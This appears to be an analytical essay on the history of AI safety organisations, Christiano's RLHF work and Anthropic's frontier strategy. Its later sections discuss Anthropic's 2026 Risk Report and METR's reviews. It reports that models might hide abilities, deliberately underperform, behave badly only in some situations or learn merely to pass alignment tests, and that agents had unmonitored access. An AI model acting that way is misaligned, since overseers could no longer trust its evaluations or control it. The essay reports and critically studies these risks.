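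Christiano had hoped to move quickly from RLHF to methods such as debate, in which AIs argue with each other so that a person can judge a question that would otherwise be too hard. He had expected such methods to give interesting results on a fairly small version of GPT-3, but conceded that he had underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100. He considered this the best argument that his work had achieved little, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF. He thought the best argument that his work had done harm was that people worried about safety had helped to train language models at all.

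He also argued that holding back useful methods does harm too, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then spend much faster once they noticed, leaving less time to study dangerous systems. One reader replied that it would be better still if people noticed and chose not to rush. Neither outcome fully occurred. After ChatGPT, investment rose enormously, but politicians also began to take the danger seriously enough for MIRI to turn to them.

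Even Habryka's upper estimate is less than four months, which is short compared with the decades since 2000. But a month just before AGI may be worth far more than an average one, because researchers would by then have the right systems to study.

### People, money and questions

The early organisations had a much clearer effect on who works on safety. Christiano finished a doctorate in 2017 and went to OpenAI. By 2021 he had left for the Alignment Research Center and was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute (Daniel Filan, 2021). He had taken over his OpenAI team from Geoffrey Irving, who moved to DeepMind, and passed it on to Jan Leike, who had come from DeepMind and later went to Anthropic. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, led an evaluation project at the Alignment Research Center that became METR, which now assesses both OpenAI and Anthropic.

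Donors moved between the organisations in the same way. Jaan Tallinn gave money to the Singularity Institute, invested in DeepMind and helped found the Future of Life Institute. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in which Dustin Moskovitz also invested. These ties made it easy for ideas to spread, but they also mean that the people best able to judge these organisations have often worked for them, funded them or lived with someone who did.

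The research questions changed more than the people did. Companies make almost no use of MIRI's proofs about successors when they train AI, and Christiano thought much early alignment research mattered only if learning from people's judgements turned out to be impractically expensive. But the worries behind the proofs remain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that models have hidden abilities, deliberately underperform, or behave badly only in certain situations. Yudkowsky's example of an AI that passes 10,000 tests raised much the same problem. The report also sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research, a modern form of his question about when a seed AI will take off.

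The subject became respectable outside this circle. In 2008, most of the AI researchers Legg met dismissed it. MIRI's *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) cites a public statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom the paper describes as the three most cited living AI scientists. MIRI's warnings and DeepMind's success probably both helped, but Hinton and Bengio changed their minds publicly only after language models had become impressive, so that progress may have influenced them more than the arguments did.

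Safety is still a small share of all AI work, and its size depends heavily on what one counts. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 20 study how to control superhuman AI and 80 teach its chatbot to follow instructions. The safety share is 2 percent if only the first group counts and 10 percent if both do. RLHF began as the first kind of work and became the second. Companies can therefore easily report more safety work without doing more, by counting the second kind as safety.

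Christiano argued that safety researchers could not have sped up AI much, because there were few of them and they were not trying to. If they were 2 percent of researchers and each contributed half as much to capability as an ordinary researcher, they would account for about 1 percent of progress, or roughly two weeks in four years. But an average is misleading if one discovery matters far more than the rest, as Habryka believed RLHF did.

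### Anthropic repeats the strategy

Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic with several other former OpenAI employees in 2021. They argued that the most serious safety problems may appear only in very capable models, and that some safety methods work only on large ones. A laboratory that wants to study these problems and methods therefore needs models at or near the frontier, which cost so much that it has to sell something. Legg had made a simpler version of this argument in 2008.

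Christiano's experience with debate supports the argument, since he could not make progress until much larger models existed. But the models didn't have to belong to a safety organisation. Outsiders can study another company's models, though they depend on its permission.

Amodei's second reason is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic puts pressure on its rivals to build AI responsibly by showing that it can be done. He says this is "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. An early decision shows both the appeal and the weakness of this idea. In 2022 Anthropic held back a version of its chatbot, Claude, partly to avoid speeding up the race. This delayed the chatbot boom only until OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude the following March.

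*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports how Amodei defended the company's record in October 2026 against Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner. Amodei pointed to actions that had lost Anthropic money or political support, such as backing California's AI safety law SB 53, delaying its Mythos model, quarrelling with the Pentagon and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin listed computing deals worth $500 billion, a team designing its own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, where Claude now leads 26 percent of development tasks. He also quoted an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

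Amodei called the spending ordinary business. A company that must stay at the frontier has to spend like its rivals, which is what its critics object to. Calvin's stronger complaint was that Anthropic had dropped a promise in its safety policy to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei said the company needed flexibility. Anthropic itself decides whether the promise still binds it, as OpenAI does with its promise to help a safer rival. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's approach might work if safety mainly requires competence and good intentions, but he thought the outlook was grim if the problems are much harder.

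Anthropic has not always been competent either. Amodei's list of costly measures includes very strong safeguards against biological weapons, but the filters that form part of them did not run for eleven months, until April 2026, on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic searched these, it found 1,197 that looked dangerous, nearly all from its own staff or from people employed to test the models. Anthropic was lucky, and it deserves credit for publishing a mistake that outsiders could hardly have discovered.

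In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" in February 2026 to "low". It argued that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities and probably don't have bad goals, and that if they do, its safeguards will probably prevent a disaster. The last claim is the weakest, because Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its measures would prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe bad goals that nobody had noticed and that affected everything it did. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company also disclosed a case in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring. Another section describes the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier company.

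That October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They relied solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

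This is a serious problem for Anthropic's strategy, which requires it to keep making its models more capable. If limited ability keeps the risk low, each more capable model weakens that protection, and alignment research has to improve quickly enough to make up for it. Researchers may not be able to tell whether it is improving fast enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says there are no settled ways to measure whether a system might try to seize control. Companies test their models' alignment, but training may only have taught the models to do well on the tests.

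Working at the frontier does give a cautious company some influence. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their reinforcement learning in 2026 after models misbehaved, and that several industry leaders, including Amodei, now want to slow AI development. A call to slow down is more convincing from someone who would lose money by it, but Anthropic weakened its case by not keeping its promise to stop unilaterally.

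METR also examined how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published its evidence separately in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement of how close Anthropic is to an AI that can improve itself.
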